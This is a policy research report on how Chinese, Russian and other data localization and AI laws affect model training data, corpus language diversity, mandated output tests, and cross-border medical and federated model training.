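The bank of questions that the model should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. A provider therefore cannot satisfy the standard with the easiest filter to build, one that refuses every question about China. The need to give acceptable answers probably affects the model's fine-tuning as much as the corpus rules affect its pretraining.

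The 90% threshold for answers covers politics, discrimination, privacy and medical accuracy combined, so a model could pass while doing poorly on one of them. The refusal test covers only the political and discrimination risks, so a high score is weak evidence that a model resists misuse.

Providers can run these tests themselves with questions they wrote, so they could make them easy to pass. The Financial Times reported in July 2024, in "China deploys censors to create socialist AI", that CAC officials were also putting their own questions to companies' models. If providers discover illegal output after launch, the Interim Measures require them to stop it, correct the model (for instance by further training), and report the matter.

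### Russia's storage law

Russia adopted its general localization law, Federal Law 242-FZ, in July 2014, and it took effect on 1 September 2015. It added a clause to the country's personal data law requiring anyone who collected Russian citizens' personal data to use databases in Russia to record, organize, accumulate, store, update and retrieve it. After LinkedIn failed to move Russian users' data to Russia, the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, won a court case and had the network blocked in November 2016.

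The law worked much like a local copy rule, except that companies had to put the data in a Russian database before they could copy it abroad. EPAM's *Localisation of Personal Data and Special Categories of Data Subjects* (2025), a briefing from a Russian law firm, explains that companies could keep "mirror" databases abroad if the Russian one held at least as much data.

Russia's localization clause has been a prohibition since 1 July 2025. B1's *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025) prints the old and new versions side by side. The old text required operators to use Russian databases for six operations when collecting data, whereas the new text forbids performing those operations in databases outside Russia. The exceptions for international agreements, court proceedings, state bodies and journalism remain. The new text no longer mentions operators,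 so it probably also binds contractors that process data for them.

Lawyers and journalists disagreed about what this changed. Under the broad reading, Russian data may no longer go abroad. SHINE's *Russia to ban overseas storage of personal data starting July 1*, a news report based on Russian media, said the change confined every stage of processing to Russia. Smakova's (2025) *From 01.07.2025 a Law Tightening the Requirements for The Localization* reports that members of the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, had taken a similar position.

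Smakova prefers a narrower reading. The ban applies "when personal data is collected", and transfer is a separate operation that is not among the six listed, so a company could still collect data in Russia and later send a copy abroad. B1 was less sure and warned that the amendment might signal a stricter approach to copies abroad. EPAM pointed out that the law does not define precisely where collection ends and use begins, which leaves companies unsure when they may start a transfer.

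Later legislation supports the narrow reading. In July 2026, Russia enacted Federal Law 265-FZ, which changes the procedure for sending personal data abroad. Parliament would have had little reason to revise that procedure if it thought it had already banned the transfers.

*Cross-border transfer of personal data in Russia* (Kurbanov and Mikheeva, 2026) describes the procedure. An exporter first notifies the regulator, Roskomnadzor. If Roskomnadzor considers the receiving country's protection adequate, the transfer can begin at once. Otherwise, the exporter must wait ten business days and may proceed if Roskomnadzor does not object.

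The law that took effect on 26 July 2026 changes how Russia decides whether a country's data protection is adequate. Until then, every party to the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, Convention 108, qualified automatically. Now Roskomnadzor must compare each country's law and practice with the treaty's requirements and decide whether the country qualifies. In *The Criteria For "Adequate" Protection of Personal Data in Foreign Countries*, Soloviova (2026) expects this to mean revising a list of 89 countries. The treaty's members were still on the list when the law took effect, so exporters had no new duties at first. But Roskomnadzor can now remove a European country without Russia leaving the treaty, and Kurbanov and Mikheeva think it is unclear what would happen to transfers already under way.

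Fines for breaking the storage rule reach 6 million rubles, or 18 million for a repeat violation. EPAM warns that regulators might also treat illegal use of a foreign database as a data breach, for which Russia introduced turnover-based fines in May 2025. As in Saudi Arabia, losing access to the market is likely a greater threat to a large company than the fines.

The chatbot developer in Canada would have to save Moscow customers' conversations in Russia first, so it could not run the chatbot from Toronto and keep the logs there. Once the conversations were in a Russian database, the developer could notify Roskomnadzor and copy them to Canada for fine-tuning, if the narrow reading is right. The personal data law can impose the same storage duty on foreign firms without a Russian office when they deal with Russian citizens under a contract or with their consent.

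### The dropped clause on Russian training data

Russia's first AI law began as a much stricter proposal. On 18 March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft on regulating AI and invited comments until 15 April. The Russian law firm KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) lists the conditions under which a model could be "sovereign" or "national":

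- all development and training had to take place in Russia;
- only Russian citizens and companies could develop, train and operate the model;
- the training datasets had to be formed in Russia by Russian citizens and companies.

The condition on datasets was ambiguous. Read literally, it concerned who compiled a dataset and where, so a Moscow company that gathered English web pages itself might have complied. Most commentators read it as requiring data of Russian origin. Either reading would have excluded the widely used open datasets that foreign groups publish.

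Businesses objected to the draft. According to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, they told the government that no existing Russian model met all the criteria, because every one used foreign components and open datasets. They also predicted higher costs, slower product launches and development moving to other countries. *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (Soluyanov, 2026) reports a further argument, that there was too little suitable Russian-language data and that models restricted to it would get worse. The companies had an interest in looser rules, and neither account quantifies the likely damage. Still, the argument matters to the question of corpus diversity because it persuaded a government that was otherwise eager to promote Russian technology.

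The draft would also have let the authorities ban or restrict "cross-border" AI technologies in cases set by Russian law. Osborn, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, quoted a lawyer who said the category covered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because they send users' questions to developers abroad. The same lawyer thought organizations could safely run Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek on their own servers, where the data would stay. The draft would have required services with more than 500,000 daily users to store Russian users' information in Russia for three years.

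The government removed the dataset condition in stages. Soluyanov wrote on 21 May that the updated draft allowed developers to use any available datasets but kept a category of "trusted" models for government systems and critical infrastructure. The version that reached the Duma in June no longer had the trusted category. It had 13 articles, down from 21, and the government had renamed it a law on supporting AI development. Meduza reports that this version contained no power to ban foreign models, and that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said businesses could still choose their technology freely.

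A presidential council on civil law found that parts of the original draft of Russia's AI law contradicted the Civil Code and weakened copyright, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Duma passed a revised bill on 8 July. The upper house approved it on 17 July, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026). It became Federal Law 243-FZ on 26 July 2026.

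### Sovereign and national models under Law 243-FZ

The law covers only "large foundation models", which must have at least a billion parameters, perform many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. It creates two special statuses for them and defines "sovereign" much more narrowly than the term is used elsewhere. A model can have government backing and be a national alternative to ChatGPT without qualifying as sovereign.

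Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists three conditions that both statuses share. The developer must be a Russian company in which the state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, control more than half the votes. Users' requests must be processed, and the data stored, in data centers that are in Russia and owned by Russian companies. The model must comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

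The statuses differ in how far a developer may rely on foreign technology:

- **Sovereign model.** The Russian developer must create and control the model at every stage, and must be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training. Denuo adds that this extends to the model's initial parameters.
- **National model.** The developer may use foreign components, including another company's base model, if they have an open-source license. It must still determine and modify the model's essential characteristics itself.

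An industry source told the Russian business outlet RBC that the state bank Sberbank's model would count as sovereign and the technology company Yandex's as national, according to Meduza. The ownership test also allows foreign investment, since a foreign partner could hold just under half the votes in a joint venture if Russians controlled the rest.

Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, contrast the AI law's localization rule with the one for personal data. The personal data law covers Russian citizens' data and allows storage in any database in Russia, while the AI law covers every user's data and requires the data center to belong to a Russian company. A developer that rents servers in Moscow from a foreign-owned firm could comply with the personal data law but still not qualify under the AI law. The two lawyers also warn that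 entering personal data into a foreign chatbot may count as a transfer abroad, which must be reported to Roskomnadzor.

The final law gives developers of both kinds of model easier access to data rather than limiting foreign training data. They may train on copyrighted works without permission, and apparently without payment, if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without technical barriers. The March draft would have extended a similar exception to AI developers in general. The final law restricts it to models with a special status, which gives developers a reason to seek that status. Denuo notes that the personal data law still applies to information about people in public sources, which limits what developers can use.

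The law takes effect in three steps, which sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) describes:

1. On 1 September 2026 its general provisions came into force.
2. On 1 March 2027 the rules on developers' duties, training on copyrighted works and labeling AI content will follow. The two statuses also start then, and the government gains the power to decide where only sovereign or national models may be used.
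3. On 1 September 2032 a transition period ends. Until then, organizations in a restricted field can keep other models that they were already using on 1 March 2027, provided that the data stays in Russia.

The government's power to close particular fields to foreign models by decree could matter more than the subsidies, although the law leaves those models legal. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example, and Российская газета's *Григоренко* (2026) reported that officials planned to introduce the approved models mainly in important critical infrastructure. A developer with no interest in government support might therefore seek the status to keep its customers.

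In late November 2026 the ministry published draft decrees to fill in the details. *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, quotes the ministry as saying that national models may be built on foreign open models but that their developers train them in Russia. Developers of both kinds of model would get access to government data for training, except personal data and legally protected secrets, and could request datasets the government does not yet offer.

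A model would go through several checks before it received either status, according to Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026). A laboratory would examine the model first, then the ministry would review the developer's application and send it to the security agencies for approval. A government commission would make the final decision, and the ministry would list the model in a public register.

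The draft names the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, as the laboratory. Federal money would pay for its work, according to the independent Russian broadcaster TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). Developers would have to disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, prove that its servers are in Russia, and give the laboratory unlimited access to the model through its API. The institute would compare the model's answers with reference material, partly by using other AI models as judges.

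The institute would update and publish its test questions no more than once a year. Outsiders could then see how officials interpret the vague phrase "traditional values". Developers could also train their models on the published questions, so a good score might reveal little about how a model answers other questions.

Antipov (2026) reported in August, in *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки*, that Russia would require the test only for models submitted for one of the two statuses. China requires assessment of most chatbots offered to the public. The Russian test could become nearly as hard to avoid if the government reserves many fields for approved models.

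President Vladimir Putin has said that Russia must control the behavior of its own models because a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly passes them on to people, according to TV Rain. His argument assumes that training data determines a model's values. The final law instead relies on checking the finished model, and it lets Russian developers use foreign data and, for national models, entire foreign base models.

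### Storage rules, corpus rules and output rules

Not all these measures are data localization, though commentators often describe them that way. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists Russia's AI bill as a "data localisation requirement" in *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law* (2026). The label fits the bill's condition on data centers but not its test of values, which a model could fail even if its data had never left Russia.

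It is more useful to separate the rules by what they regulate.

| What the rule regulates | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Where data is kept | Local storage for critical operators and very large holders; conditions on export | First collection in Russian databases; notice before export; Russian data centers for sovereign and national models |
| What a corpus may contain | Rejection of sources with over 5% illegal or unhealthy content; a mix of foreign and domestic sources | No requirement for Russian data since the government dropped the March clause |
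| What a model may say | Pass rates for answers and refusals before public launch | Planned test of legality and values for models seeking a special status |

A rule about where data is stored does not necessarily change what data a model is trained on. For example, a company in Beijing can keep all its servers in China and still train mostly on foreign web pages.

Corpus rules govern training data directly, wherever it is. China's 5% threshold applies to both foreign and domestic websites, and a company could violate it without sending any data across a border. If a Chinese model lacked information about a forbidden subject, this threshold would be a more likely cause than the export limits.

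A provider can comply with a rule about a model's outputs without changing its training data, either by fine-tuning the model to give approved answers or by adding a filter that blocks other answers. The underlying model may still contain the suppressed information, and someone who downloads its parameters might recover it by training the model further. A chatbot's refusal to answer is therefore weak evidence that the information was missing from its training data.

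The three kinds of rule can still reinforce each other. Developers who know their models will be tested on political answers have a reason to remove risky text before training, even where no rule on the training corpus requires it. Requiring models to run in domestic data centers also makes it easier for officials to inspect them or switch them off. To show that localization itself changed a model, a researcher would have to separate its effect from the effects of content rules that the same government enforces on the same companies.

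## Do these laws make the text that general models learn from less diverse?

Data localization laws probably don't directly make training text much less diverse, because general language models learn mostly from public text, which these laws rarely reach. No published study seems to have compared a training corpus before and after such a law, so the size of any effect can only be inferred. The laws could still remove some text indirectly, and a loss too small to notice in the whole corpus could badly damage a model's ability in one language.

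### The claim that transfer limits leave people out

*Data transfer risk for AI*, an entry in IBM's public catalog of AI risks, says that restrictions on data transfers can reduce the supply of training data and "lead to poorly represented data." As evidence, it cites a single research article, which argues that localization gives developers less data and makes tailored AI harder to build. IBM gives China's localization laws and the GDPR as examples, but it doesn't estimate how much text either has kept out of any corpus or identify which people are missing as a result.

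*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) draws its catalog of risks from earlier research, real-world examples and experts. That is a sensible way to list what might go wrong, but it doesn't show how often it does. The claim that these laws make training data less diverse is also much more plausible for medical, financial and user data, which developers can't find on the open web, than for general text.

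### What general corpora contain

A general corpus consists mostly of public web pages, books and computer code. Many developers get their web pages from Common Crawl, an American nonprofit that regularly copies a large sample of the web and lets anyone download it. Its June 2026 crawl contained 2.10 billion pages. Other groups usually filter the pages before training. The best-known filtered collections are FineWeb, which is in English, and FineWeb2, which covers other languages.

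Common Crawl keeps its archive in northern Virginia. A Hindi recipe or a Russian football report in that archive is therefore already stored outside its home country, and developers don't need an export permit from the site that published it.

Localization laws mainly apply to organizations that hold collected data, so a newspaper in Riyadh or Moscow can keep its subscribers' records on a local server and still make its articles available to readers and crawlers everywhere. Copyright and licenses restrict books and code far more than localization does. Russia's proposed condition on domestic datasets would have changed training corpora directly, but the government dropped it.

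The law on personal data on public pages is less settled. India's 2023 Act exempts details people publish about themselves, but a page may also contain details about them that someone else posted. Russia's storage clause prohibits recording citizens' data in foreign databases during collection. Read literally, it could cover a crawler that saves a Moscow dentist's home page on a server in Virginia.

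The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Lindqvist* case of 2003 that a woman who put personal data on a web page had not transferred it to every country where people could read it. That ruling helps people who publish web pages, but it leaves open whether a company transfers personal data when it copies a page abroad and trains a model on it. If regulators treated that copying as a transfer, localization laws would apply to a large part of every web corpus, because so many pages contain personal details.

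### Blocked sites, closed apps and departing companies

Localization could also reduce the amount of public text indirectly. Website operators might block foreign visitors or crawlers, people might move their conversations to closed national apps, and foreign companies might leave a market and take down their pages.

The available figures suggest that Russian is more common in Common Crawl than on the web as a whole. It should be scarcer there if Russian operators had blocked foreign crawlers on a large scale. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Russian accounts for 6.5% of Common Crawl's pages, more than any other listed language except English. W3Techs found Russian on 3.6% of websites in February 2026. However, the first figure counts pages and the second counts sites, so the difference may arise because Russian sites have more pages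 each. Some important sites could also be missing from Common Crawl without changing the total much.

Chinese fits the theory better. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that 19.0% of all web pages are in Chinese, but Chinese makes up only about 5% of Common Crawl. Blocking could explain part of the gap, but so could the crawler's choice of sites. OBDILCI estimates that only 2.8% of pages on the million most visited sites are in Chinese, so a crawler that favored popular sites would also collect little Chinese.

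Closed apps are another possible explanation. Crawlers cannot read group chats on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, or most posts that require an account. *Infini-News* (2026) describes an index of 1.36 billion news articles that Common Crawl has collected since August 2016. The index contains 88.3 million articles in Russian and 20.1 million in Hindi, but only 15.6 million in Chinese. The Chinese count could be low because Chinese publishers moved their readers into apps, or because the news crawler knew of few Chinese outlets.

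Even if text is missing from public crawls because people write it in closed apps, localization laws may not be the cause. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009, eight years before its Cybersecurity Law took effect. Foreign apps can also be just as closed as domestic ones. For example, public crawls don't include an Indian family's WhatsApp chats.

The evidence that companies leave is mostly stated intentions, such as those of the few firms in the OECD questionnaire that expected to end their international operations. Russia's 2016 block of LinkedIn is an actual case, but much of LinkedIn requires a login, so the block probably removed little text from public corpora. W3Techs' yearly figures show that the share of websites in Russian kept growing, peaking at 8.6% around 2021. It might have grown faster without the block, and nobody seems to have counted the lost pages.

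### How one language can disappear from the average

A common way to summarize diversity is the effective number of languages, which is exp(H), where

H = −Σ p ln p

and p is each language's share of the pages. Ten languages with equal shares give a value of 10. If one language had nearly all the pages, the value would be close to 1.

The calculation below uses recent Common Crawl shares. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists 30 languages in the March 2026 crawl, including English at 41.06%, German at 5.98%, Chinese at 4.99% and Arabic at 0.65%. It omits Russian, for which the calculation uses the 6.5% above, and Hindi, which *Chitrakshara* (2026) puts at about 0.2%.

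*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that Turkish made up 1.35% of pages in the July 2026 crawl and Persian 0.70%. English had 40.58% of pages in that crawl and Arabic still had 0.65%, so their shares changed little between March and July.

Together with the 14 largest languages in the March list, these figures cover 18 languages and 85% of pages. The calculation divides the remaining 15% equally among 20 other languages, which gives an effective number of languages of 12.7. It then removes 90% of the pages in one language at a time and recalculates every share. This assumed loss is far larger than any that researchers have attributed to a localization law.

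| Language that loses 90% of its pages | Share before | Share after | Effective number of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12.7 |
| Hindi | 0.2% | 0.02% | 12.6 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 0.07% | 12.5 |
| Chinese | 4.99% | 0.52% | 12.0 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 0.69% | 12.0 |

Removing 90% of Arabic pages would cut the total number of pages by 0.585%, lower H from 2.543 to 2.524, and reduce the effective number by about 2%. Arabic would then have roughly as many pages as Nepali has now. The same removal for Hindi would reduce the effective number by less than 1%. If all four languages lost 90% of their pages at once, the effective number would drop only to 11.0.

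The starting value would be 8.1 if the remaining 15% of pages were all in one language and 16.2 if they were spread equally over 100 languages. But in both cases, losing Hindi lowers the value by less than 1%, losing Arabic lowers it by about 2%, and losing either Chinese or Russian lowers it by between 4% and 8%.

The shares are approximate because Common Crawl uses software to detect each page's languages and counts only the first one it returns. Burkert and colleagues warn that the counts probably miss some text in non-Latin scripts. Dialects are even harder to study. *CommonLID* (2026), a collection of web text for testing language detectors, has 26,152 lines of Standard Arabic but only 229 of Najdi, a dialect of central Saudi Arabia.

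The share of text in each language can also stay the same when the countries it comes from change. If a corpus lost all its Arabic pages from Saudi Arabia but gained as many from Egypt, its Arabic share would not change.

### What a model loses when a language loses text

Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Translation quality had a 0.86 correlation with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl. Under this relationship, a 90% cut in a language's share would lower quality about as much for Chinese as for Hindi. The correlation may overstate the effect of the amount of text, because AI companies also spend more on testing and fine-tuning for large languages. The gap between languages has been narrowing with each new generation of models.

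Training experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 of them, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They varied the mixture of languages and measured each model's loss, its error in predicting text it had not seen, in 48 languages. They then fitted this formula to the loss in each language:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

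N is the size of the model, D is the effective amount of text in the language, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. D is the sum of the language's own text, a weighted amount of text from the three languages most often trained alongside it, and a weighted amount from all other languages. Text counts for less each time it is repeated.

Accounting for transfer from other languages makes the predictions much more accurate. On held-out mixtures, the full formula explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 64% for a version that counted only the language's own text.

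Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers have 10 billion words of text in a language, and that training on other languages helps as much as another 5 billion would. Losing 90% of the language's own text would cut the effective amount from 15 billion words to 6 billion, a drop of 60%. A developer could train on the remaining billion words repeatedly, but each repetition would help less. Hindi already has this problem. Longpre and colleagues found that models' results in Hindi began to suffer in longer training runs because the models had seen the same text too often.

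Transfer from other languages would make up for lost text better in some languages than in others. The researchers measured transfer by comparing a model trained equally on two languages with a model trained on only one of them. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages they compared. Partners helped more when they shared a script. Russian and Ukrainian helped each other about equally, so Russian could probably recover some of its loss from Ukrainian text. Urdu shares much of its grammar with Hindi and its script with Arabic, but it transferred badly with every language in the comparison.

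Other studies broadly agree that transfer from other languages helps but doesn't replace text in the language itself. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) found that, in models of up to 1.46 billion parameters, total transfer from other languages predicts the loss in each language. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) kept the amount of non-English text fixed and added English. The 3-billion-parameter models performed about the same in the other languages, which suggests that adding more English wouldn't make up for missing Hindi text.

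Transfer between languages does not seem to depend much on pages that mix two languages. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing such pages from the training data lowered the share of exact answers on one question-answering test from 30.4% to 27.5%, but results on most other tests of understanding stayed within 1–2% of the original.

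All these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Larger models should cope better with many languages, since Longpre and colleagues found that extra capacity reduces how much adding languages hurts performance. According to their formula, a developer who quadruples the number of languages and makes the model 1.4 times as large needs 32% less text in each language to keep the same loss.

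Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can partly make up for text missing from pretraining. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) replaced 2,000 of 24,000 English training examples with Tamil ones, and average scores on the Tamil tasks those examples covered rose from 71.6 to 79.5. But the choice of base model mattered more than the mix of examples. Qwen3.8 still scored about 12 points worse in Tamil than in English with every mix tested, while Gemma 4 scored only 4 points worse without any fine-tuning. A country whose text is missing from pretraining could therefore recover some of the lost quality through fine-tuning, but probably not all of it.

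### Which countries the text comes from

Researchers can only roughly estimate a page's country from its web address. Common Crawl assigns national endings such as .ru to a continent and leaves out .com and .net, which companies use everywhere. *Corpus of Global Language Use*, an older audit, used Common Crawl pages to assemble 423 billion words from 158 countries and compared them with population data. The audit shows that a large geographic sample is feasible, but it did not test the effect of any law.

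The news index *Infini-News* contains 48.1 million articles from .ru addresses and 88.3 million in Russian, so at least 40 million Russian-language articles came from other addresses. If every .ru site disappeared from the crawl, a model could still learn Russian from news published elsewhere. But it would learn much less about Russian towns and local politics, and measures of language diversity would not show that loss.

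*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media and looked for the same outlets in two text corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb2. State media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 5.3% in Arabic, 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. When a language has few independent sites, the text in that language can therefore rely heavily on a government's account of events. These percentages don't measure how that affects a model's answers.

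The same audit found that editorially independent outlets supplied 61% of English state-media pages in a 2013 crawl, and government-controlled outlets supplied 39%. By mid-2025, the independent outlets' share had fallen to 6% and the government-controlled outlets' share had risen to 93%. This may be because public broadcasters began blocking crawlers while government-controlled outlets kept allowing them. If so, robots.txt files changed the mix of sources far more than any localization law is known to have done, although state media still made up less than half a percent of all English pages.

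### Other reasons for missing text

A country's publishing habits and wealth affect its share of the web more obviously than its data laws do. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports 9.1 billion words of Lithuanian and 1.9 billion of Tamil, although Lithuanian has about three million speakers and Tamil has 85 million.

The diversity of the text also depends on how organizations choose to crawl the web. Common Crawl says that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and has asked speakers of other languages to help it find more sites.

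Developers then discard much of what the crawlers collect. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss model, reports that its developers kept only 10% or 33% of the FineWeb2 documents in 20 well-supplied languages, including Russian, Chinese and Arabic. They discarded about as much text as the extreme scenario in the table removes, though they tried to keep the best documents, whereas blocking transfers across borders would remove text regardless of quality. Longpre and colleagues note that only 8% of the text Meta used for Llama 3 was not in English. For Russian and Chinese, at least, developers have often had more text than they chose to use.

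Copyright and censorship could also narrow a corpus, even in a country with no localization law. Copyright can keep a scanned library out of a corpus even if the scans are already stored in the United States. Censors can order a website to delete a page before a crawler finds it, and China's corpus rules make domestic developers reject whole sources.

Localization does not appear to be the main reason for missing text. Russia has had a general storage law since 2015 and India has none in force, but Common Crawl has roughly thirty times as many pages in Russian as in Hindi, even though OBDILCI estimates that each language has about 3.8% of the web. This comparison can't rule out a smaller effect. It involves only two languages, and OBDILCI's estimates differ sharply from those of other surveys. It gives English 20% of web pages, while W3Techs finds English on about half of all websites.

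### Do localization laws lead countries to build new datasets?

India and Saudi Arabia have both built their own datasets, but localization does not seem to be the reason. Supporters of data sovereignty sometimes argue that control over data encourages countries to build such datasets, which would add diversity.

*VAANI* (2026) describes a project to record speech in districts across India, typically about 200 hours in each. In Hamirpur, the team recorded 206 hours in seven languages. The whole collection has 14,868 hours of Hindi, of which 957 have been transcribed. At 150 words a minute, those transcripts would contain under 9 million words. FineWeb2 has more than 20 million documents in Hindi, so the recordings add very little text. They are valuable because many of the speakers use words and accents that rarely appear on news sites.

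India's main localization power, Rule 13, doesn't take effect until May 2027, so it cannot have prompted this work. Google, a foreign company, helped fund the work.

*Chitrakshara* describes a dataset of images and text in Indian languages. Its developers extracted it from 95 Common Crawl releases, mostly from pages on sites such as Indian news portals. They made Indian text easier to use, but they relied on an American archive of pages that were already public. Stricter export rules would not have helped them, and a ban on foreign crawlers would have left them with less data.

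Saudi Arabia's SDAIA worked with the state broadcaster on SADA, a set of about 668 hours of transcribed television recordings, much of it in Saudi dialects. SADA adds to the text in general crawls, because the Arabic in those crawls is mostly Standard Arabic and web crawlers don't transcribe television. The government could release it because it controlled the broadcaster's archive, and that control didn't depend on a law against exporting personal data.

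SDAIA also put the recordings online, so developers in other countries can train on them. If a government paid for similar recordings and then banned their export, only its own country's models would become more diverse.

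## What happens to models trained on medical, financial and user data that cannot leave a country?

Medical models often lose accuracy when used in a foreign country, and export restrictions can stop developers from importing the local records that would help. Developers can recover much of the lost accuracy by sending the model to that country and training it on the records there. This may not satisfy the law, because a trained model can retain traces of its training data. Most of the published evidence comes from hospitals, and much less covers payments or chat logs.

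Localization laws affect medical, financial and user data more than web text, partly because hospitals, banks and phone companies hold it, so regulators know which organizations to inspect and can threaten their licenses. Many laws also specifically cover these types of data. India's central bank has a localization rule for payment records, and China classifies health records, bank accounts and voiceprints as sensitive. Exporting sensitive data from China requires official approval once it covers 10,000 people, a threshold that a single medical dataset can easily reach.

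### What a medical model loses abroad

Researchers usually report a model's AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the condition than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, trained a COVID-19 detection model on almost 116,000 patient visits in Oxford, then tested it on 3,431 patients in two Vietnamese hospitals. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, used 40,248 intensive care admissions from Boston and 17,902 from Amsterdam to train models that predict septic shock, a deadly complication of infection. *International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival* covers a Dutch model that predicts how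 long children's kidney transplants will last. Its developers tested it on 356 patients in Germany and 1,622 in France.

Two other studies found little or no loss. *External validation of a deep-learning model to predict severe acute kidney injury* tested an American model on 10,596 patients in Amsterdam. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) trained the Delphi-2M model on data from 402,799 British volunteers to predict more than 1,000 diseases, then applied it unchanged to data from 1.93 million Danes.

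| Model | AUROC at home | AUROC abroad | AUROC of a model trained at the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Britain to Vietnam | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58 and 0.52 | 0.66 at both hospitals |
| Septic shock, Boston to Amsterdam | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Septic shock, Amsterdam to Boston | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Kidney transplants after 10 years, Netherlands to Germany and France | 0.77 | 0.63 and 0.60 | – |
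| Acute kidney injury, United States to Amsterdam | Comparable | 0.91 | – |
| Many diseases, Britain to Denmark | 0.69 | 0.67 | – |

The last column gives the fairest comparison, because some hospitals' patients are harder to diagnose than others. The Vietnamese hospitals specialized in infectious diseases and took severe cases. Between 65% and 75% of their patients had COVID-19, and many of the rest had infections that resemble it. The British model was trained on everyone who came to an emergency department, including people with unrelated problems such as broken legs. Even a model trained in Vietnam reached only 0.66 at the Vietnamese hospitals, so the move between countries explains only part of the drop.

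Export law doesn't seem to have caused any of these losses. The Boston and Amsterdam hospitals publish anonymized records, so Tan and colleagues could combine them. Their pooled model scored 0.84 in Amsterdam and 0.75 in Boston, better than the imported models but worse than the local ones. (The local score for Boston comes from an earlier study.) The hospitals record different things. A common kidney measurement was missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data but almost always present in Boston. Amsterdam also gives patients' ages only in bands to protect their privacy, which removes detail that a model could use.

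Yang and colleagues got permission from ethics committees in Vietnam and a British health research regulator. These studies therefore measure how much health systems differ. A localization law adds to the problem only if it prevents a developer from using local records to correct for those differences.

### Sending the model to the records

A foreign developer can send a trained model into a country and have a hospital there fine-tune it. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the British model on records from the hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, its AUROC there rose from 0.58 to 0.71. The model trained only on that hospital's records reached 0.66. In Hanoi, fine-tuning on the hospital's records did no better than training a new model on them.

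A model can also be pretrained abroad and then fine-tuned on local data. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (Zhang, 2026) pretrained models on the records of almost four million Taiwanese patients and fine-tuned them on American hospital records. The AUROC for predicting death within 90 days was 0.914 with Taiwanese pretraining, 0.924 with American pretraining and 0.888 with no pretraining. Across the three tasks tested, Taiwanese pretraining gave about 70% of the benefit of American pretraining.

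A hospital needs computers and skilled staff to do this, and Yang and colleagues warn that many hospitals in poorer countries lack both. A hospital could instead export synthetic patient histories. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to generate such histories and trained a second model only on them. Its score on real patients was about three percentage points below the original's. A hospital would still have to check that the synthetic histories didn't reproduce real ones.

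### How federated training works

In federated training, sites exchange model updates instead of records, usually in rounds:

1. A coordinator sends every site the same model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own records for a short time.
3. Each site sends back its changed weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or just the changes.
4. The coordinator averages the weights and sends out the new model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

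The standard averaging rule is

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

where w_k is the set of weights from site k, n_k is the number of records at that site and n is the total number of records. A site with twice as many records therefore has twice as much influence.

Imagine that Indian hospitals have 90,000 records and Saudi hospitals have 10,000. One of the model's weights determines how much a high blood sugar reading raises a patient's predicted risk of kidney disease. After local training, this weight is 2 in India and 8 in Saudi Arabia. The coordinator calculates

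0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6

The result is 0.6 away from the best value for Indian patients and 5.4 away from the best value for Saudi patients. If harm grows with the square of the distance, the average Saudi patient suffers 81 times as much harm as the average Indian patient.

Giving the countries equal influence would set the weight at 5 and make their errors equal, but it would almost triple the average error over all 100,000 patients. Pooling the records would not help the Saudi patients either, because in this simple case a model trained on the pooled records would also arrive at 2.6. The Saudi hospitals could instead fine-tune the shared model on their own patients' records.

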